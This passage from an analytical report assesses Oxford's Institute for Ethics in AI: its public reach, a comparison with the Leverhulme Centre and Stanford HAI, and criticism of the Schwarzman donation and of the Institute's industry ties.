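Green's warning also shows how the Institute's members usually enter public debate. A newspaper had a story about chatbots and quoted a researcher who had studied the problem. The quotation is good evidence that a journalist valued her expertise, but readers may not have learned anything about the Institute. A feature such as the one in the Sunday Times in January 2023 gives more room to an argument. It appeared within two months of ChatGPT's release, and the sudden demand for people who could explain the technology accounts for its timing at least as much as anything the Institute did.

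In a March 2023 column for Nature, Carissa Véliz argued that chatbots should not use emojis, because people respond emotionally to anything that resembles a face and a machine has no feelings to express. Her larger concern was manipulation, since a chatbot that seems fond of its users can more easily persuade them to buy a product or share personal information.

Shany's white paper is more permissive than Véliz's approach. He would require chatbots to disclose that they are artificial, and he lists impersonating humans as a possible technique of manipulation. But he also notes that some people knowingly treat an AI companion as a real person, or benefit from the illusion, which he considers a reason not to make the right absolute. Disclosure does little for a lonely user who has become attached to a companion they know is software, whereas Véliz's approach would change how the software behaves.

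Shany argues that AI systems cannot feel or authentically convey compassion, so replacing people with them in care removes an important source of wellbeing. This fits Shadbolt and Hampson's point about simulated virtue. Shany accepts services that combine people and machines, however, so his argument doesn't rule out robots or chatbots. Under his proposal, a care home could use a robot for lifting or reminders, provided that residents still had human contact when it mattered. The proposal is harder to apply in a home that can't recruit enough staff, where residents may have no company without a machine.

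Much of this material reached the public through Oxford's own channels. When the white paper came out, Shany also wrote an "Expert Comment" for the University's website and recorded a podcast, both of which the Institute for Ethics in AI promoted in *Professor Yuval Shany publishes white paper on an International AI Bill*. Harcourt and Green published comment pieces that same month. These are useful summaries for readers who look for them, but a university can publish an article on its own website without persuading an outside editor to print it. Véliz's Nature column and TED talk did have to pass outside selection, so they are better evidence that people beyond Oxford wanted to hear the argument.

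These appearances don't show how many people the Institute reached or whether it changed their minds. The Institute reported "significant regional engagement and media interest" in Shany's lecture tour but gave no figures for attendance, readers or viewers. That coverage was about one fellow's visit and research. For a project with young people, such as the one involving the BBC, a useful measure would be whether the participants understood or used AI differently afterwards.

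## How the Institute compares with Cambridge and Stanford, and what critics say

### Three institutes side by side

Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Stanford HAI are the natural comparisons because, like the Institute, they bring philosophers and social scientists together with computer scientists. The Leverhulme Centre is closer to the Institute in subject, with programmes on trust, justice and the philosophy of AI. Stanford HAI is much larger and more open about its finances. Its *HAI Annual Report 2025* lists income of $36.2 million and spending of $34.5 million for 2024–25. A dash in the table means that evidence was not readily available.

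| Measure | The Institute | Leverhulme Centre | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Announced 2019, launched 2021 | 2016 | 2019 |
| Funding | Undisclosed share of a £185m gift, plus other donors | £10m from the Leverhulme Trust | $36.2m income in 2024–25 |
| Staff | 37, of whom about 15 are senior staff, academics or postdocs | – | About 45 academics, policy fellows and postdocs, plus administrators |
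| Best-known product | Probably the proposed AI bill of human rights | Probably the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest that set AI systems tests designed for animals | The yearly AI Index |
| Use in policy | No adopted text traced to it | – | Helped to write a report that preceded a California AI law |
| Citations or media mentions, same source and period | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because nobody appears to have published a count of news coverage for all three institutes over the same period. Stanford HAI reported more than 440 news stories about the 2025 AI Index in its first week, but that is its own count for a single publication. The Institute also keeps a media page, but comparing it with Stanford's count would mostly reflect the work of the two press offices. The table can't rank the two British institutes because the Cambridge column has too many gaps.

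The Leverhulme Centre's grant averages £1 million a year over its first decade, not counting any other income. Stanford HAI takes in more than twenty times that in a single year, but it passes much of the money on. It gave $12.8 million to Stanford researchers in 2024–25, and its *2024 HAI Annual Report* (2025) says that faculty in all seven of the university's schools have received a total of $45 million since 2019. HAI can therefore list work in medicine or law that would belong to another department at Oxford. The attribution problem is at least as bad at Stanford, and it may get worse, because the university announced in May 2026 that it was combining HAI with its data science programme (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*).

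Size explains a good part of Stanford's lead in policy publications. In 2024–25 Stanford HAI published 13 policy briefs, issue briefs and white papers, or about 0.29 for each of its 45 researchers. If the Institute publishes one white paper a year, a little more often than the 17 months between its papers on Aristotle and on the bill of rights would suggest, that is about 0.07 for each of its 15 researchers. Stanford's lead is then 13 to 1 in total but roughly 4 to 1 per researcher. The remaining gap may not mean much, since a policy brief is usually far shorter than either of the Institute's papers, and many of Stanford's 45 researchers have their main jobs in other departments.

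Stanford HAI's influence on policy is better documented. Its researchers contributed to a 2025 report on how to govern the most capable AI models, at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Stanford HAI describes the report as a reference point in the debates that led to SB-53, which it calls the state's first significant law on such models. This is Stanford's own account, and legislators might have passed the law anyway. But the governor asked for the work before the state legislated, and no one can show as strong a link between Shany's white paper and Resolution 63/15. The law professor Daniel Ho, a senior fellow at Stanford HAI, also worked with San Francisco to deploy an AI system for searching the city's laws. No city appears to have used software from the Institute in a comparable way.

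### What the AI Index does for Stanford

Much of Stanford HAI's visibility comes from the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on subjects from computing power to public opinion. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out in April 2026 and has nine chapters. Two of its headline findings are that 73% of AI experts expect the technology to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and that documented AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in a year.

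Reporters can put figures like these into almost any story about AI, as the press mentions on Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page show. Within days of publication, The Hill cited the gap between experts and the public in an article about violent attacks and tension over AI. Forbes used a point about AI in medicine in a piece on the risks of an Anthropic model. In September the Associated Press cited the Index in a story about China. Stanford HAI also offers the charts and raw data for free, and people had downloaded the 2025 edition 114,497 times by that September.

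The AI Index keeps Stanford's name in the news even when the story isn't about Stanford's research. United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* describes it as widely considered the most comprehensive independent account of the state of AI. But quoting a statistic is not the same as adopting a proposal, and Oxford's Institute mostly produces arguments, which are harder to quote briefly.

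The Institute has no regular publication of this kind. The nearest thing is its *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog*, which carried five posts between mid-February and mid-November 2025, one of them announcing the Accelerator Fellowship Programme. Money is probably not the only obstacle. The 2026 Index lists only seven staff and student researchers, but they had an 18-member steering committee, dozens of contributors, and data from organisations such as LinkedIn and McKinsey. The Institute could manage a smaller yearly survey, such as a count of how many British care providers use chatbots, and under what rules. This would build on Green's research and give journalists a reason to come back each year.

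### Which Oxford institute?

Anyone counting the Institute's press appearances would also have to separate them from those of its neighbours. The Oxford Internet Institute is the easiest to confuse with it, because the two share the Schwarzman Centre and some people. Hertog has a joint post, and Lily Rodel, who is listed as a research assistant at the Institute for Ethics in AI, is doing a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute.

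The two bodies also write about the same questions. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argued on the University's website that the public should demand more from AI companies than promises of economic growth. Brent Mittelstadt, a professor of data ethics, and Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation, both work at the Oxford Internet Institute, but a reader who remembers only that they are Oxford professors could easily credit the article to the Institute for Ethics in AI.

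A month later the same website published Philippa Webb's *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* (2026), about the many AI tools that never get past a pilot. Webb directs another body, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Researchers at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which specialises in practical ethics, work on the ethics of predictive technologies, a subject close to that of Véliz's *Prophecy*.

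A search for "Oxford" and "AI ethics" would therefore credit the Institute with other people's work. Searching for its full name would miss articles that describe someone like Véliz only as an Oxford philosopher. Someone would have to read the articles and check where each person worked at the time.

### Annual reports and outside reviews

An annual report would make some of this easier, but the Institute for Ethics in AI doesn't appear to publish one. Its website has menu entries for publications, white papers and media coverage, but none for an annual or impact report. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, which belongs to the same Faculty of Philosophy, does publish one. Its 43-page *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) covers new staff, books, research projects, teaching, policy work and committee service.

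That report has its own weaknesses. It has no chapter on finance, unlike Stanford HAI's, and some of its figures make the institute look good but are not very informative. For example, every visitor who filled in the feedback form strongly agreed that they had enjoyed the visit. But the report also describes work that outsiders can check, such as a free online tool that takes museum trustees through the ethics of returning a cultural object. The Uehiro institute says museums in Britain and abroad have welcomed the tool, and a sceptic could ask them whether they have used it.

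No formal outside review of the Institute appears to be public. The UK's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), last reported in 2022, on research published up to the end of 2020, before the Institute launched. The next exercise, REF 2029, will be the first real opportunity for outside assessors to look at the Institute's work. But the REF grades universities by subject, so assessors will consider the philosophers' books together with those of Oxford's other philosophers, and may consider work by the lawyers and computer scientists under other subjects.

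The framework also assesses impact beyond universities, through case studies that each university chooses and must support with evidence. Oxford could submit one on the bill of human rights or on AI in social care. The University would then have to document who used the research and what changed as a result, which is the evidence now missing. But the published grades cover all of a subject's case studies together, so the Institute would still not receive its own grade.

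### Objections to the gift

Most published criticism concerns Schwarzman's money and would apply to any centre he funded. In September 2019 academics, students, councillors and residents published an open letter against the donation. It had 42 signatories at first, according to Cherwell's *Billionaire’s Oxford donation sparks protest*, and later more than 100. The signatories wrote that the money came from the "exploitation and disenfranchisement" of vulnerable people in many countries. They accused Blackstone of contributing to deforestation in the Amazon and to the shortage of affordable housing.

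Blackstone rejected both charges. It said that neither it nor the Brazilian company it had invested in had any interest in the road that critics linked to deforestation, and that it had added more than 64,000 rental homes to the world's supply since 2012. *Back to the Future* (Fooks, 2026) describes a related complaint from early 2020, when the Oxford branch of the University and College Union, which represents lecturers, argued that the gift contradicted the University's stated aims on equality, diversity and climate change.

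The University answered that its due diligence had covered ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, and that its policies don't allow gifts to influence academic freedom or content. The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, asked whether critics really thought Oxford should turn down "the biggest gift in modern times", and told the BBC that donors with differing political views were welcome, as The Independent reported. Her reply is about what the money would pay for and doesn't address the objection to how Schwarzman had made it.

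The campaigners had a stronger case when they complained about secrecy. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Jacob (2019) reported that a non-disclosure agreement covered the negotiations and that the University had refused to publish its ethical review. Jacob belonged to one of the groups that signed the letter, but he quotes the University's own explanation, which was that disclosure would deter future donors and put it at a disadvantage against other universities. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the review was, which is awkward for an institute whose own white paper calls for transparency and accountability.

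The campaigners' later demands included a guarantee against job losses and an elected body to examine donations, according to Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action*. A milder objection appeared in the student newspaper The Oxford Blue, where a contributor was willing to accept such gifts but not to put the donors' names on buildings.

None of this shows that the donor has influenced the research. Schwarzman does take a close interest in what he pays for. Fooks cites a report that he dismissed Yale's list of projects in need of money, and he then funded a student centre there. The Oxford institute presumably exists partly because AI interests him. But choosing the subject is different from choosing the conclusions. The Institute's first Director went on to co-write a white paper that warned against technology serving a narrow elite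 and called for much more participatory democracy, positions that a financier seeking agreeable research would not have wanted.

### Is the work too useful to the powerful?

Georgie Fooks, a writer and translator with a doctorate in Latin American literature, argues in the London Magazine that the Institute reveals what the humanities must do to get funding. She writes that "they must become useful to the world's elites", by anticipating the problems of technologies that the wealthy insist on developing. In her view, such work treats AI as inevitable and leaves scholars to manage the consequences. She adds that "ethics in AI" could be a contradiction in terms, given the plagiarism she sees in language models and the environmental harm of data centres.

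Some evidence supports Fooks's picture of the Institute. Schwarzman called AI "really unstoppable" when he announced the gift in 2019, and the Institute runs a fee-based course for senior leaders and has a preference for famous fellows. But the published work fits her picture badly. Ober and Tasioulas concluded that nobody should try to build artificial general intelligence, rather than accepting it as inevitable. Shany's proposals would protect people claiming welfare or seeking immigration status, and Green studies the care of older people. Fooks discusses none of these works. Her essay is mainly about the building and the future of the humanities. The Institute does not appear to have replied to it.

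Her argument is strongest when applied to the questions researchers never ask. A rich donor has no need to censor a paper on whether society should have less AI if the available jobs and fellowships attract people who want to improve AI instead. Reading the Institute's publications can't settle whether this happens, because they don't show which papers went unwritten. One could compare its topics with those of an ethics institute that has no technology money, but nobody appears to have done so.

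The worry about dependence on the AI industry is easier to test. In 2019 the University was already seeking industry partners for the Institute. The HAI Lab has since worked closely with the Cosmos Institute, and the two developed a lecture series with the Institute for Ethics in AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the second lecture. This gave a senior figure from a leading AI company a respectable platform, but it is not evidence that Anthropic pays the Institute or has any say in its research. An AI ethics institute is also better informed if it hears from the people building AI.

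The Cosmos Institute has a definite political outlook that favours decentralisation, though it isn't an AI company. Its support for the Aristotle white paper evidently didn't ensure that the paper matched its views, since its chairman, McCord, criticised the paper in public. It is harder to tell whether funding has influenced Koralus's work. Cosmos supports his lab, and he argues for AI that supports decentralised truth-seeking, which is close to what McCord wants. Koralus may well have reached that view without any encouragement. But funders can also shape a field by choosing people who already agree with them, and this would look the same from outside.

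Stanford HAI has much closer ties to industry than the Institute is known to have. It reported raising $22 million through its industry programmes in 2024–25, and companies' affiliate fees helped to fund more than 50 new research projects. Clark sits on the AI Index's steering committee, as does James Manyika of Google. But Stanford HAI's annual report shows how much of its income comes from gifts, endowment and sponsored research. Without similar accounts from Oxford, outsiders cannot tell what share of the Institute's income comes from companies or from people who made their money in technology.

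### Favourable verdicts

There is little outside praise for the Institute as a whole, and about as little detailed criticism of its research. The Philosophical Gourmet Report, which ranks philosophy departments by surveying philosophers, places Oxford first in the world for applied ethics, according to the Uehiro institute's annual report. The philosophers surveyed are qualified to judge, but their praise is for the University, which has many ethicists outside the Institute.

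The fellows are a better sign of esteem. Russell, Nelson and Tang don't much need £2,000 a month or another credential, so their joining suggests they think the Institute is worth some of their time. The BBC's decision to work with it on a project about young people and trust suggests similar confidence. But in each case, Oxford's name may have mattered more than anything the Institute had published.

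Harcourt replaced Tasioulas as Director in autumn 2025, so even well-informed praise or criticism based on the Institute's first four years may now be partly out of date.
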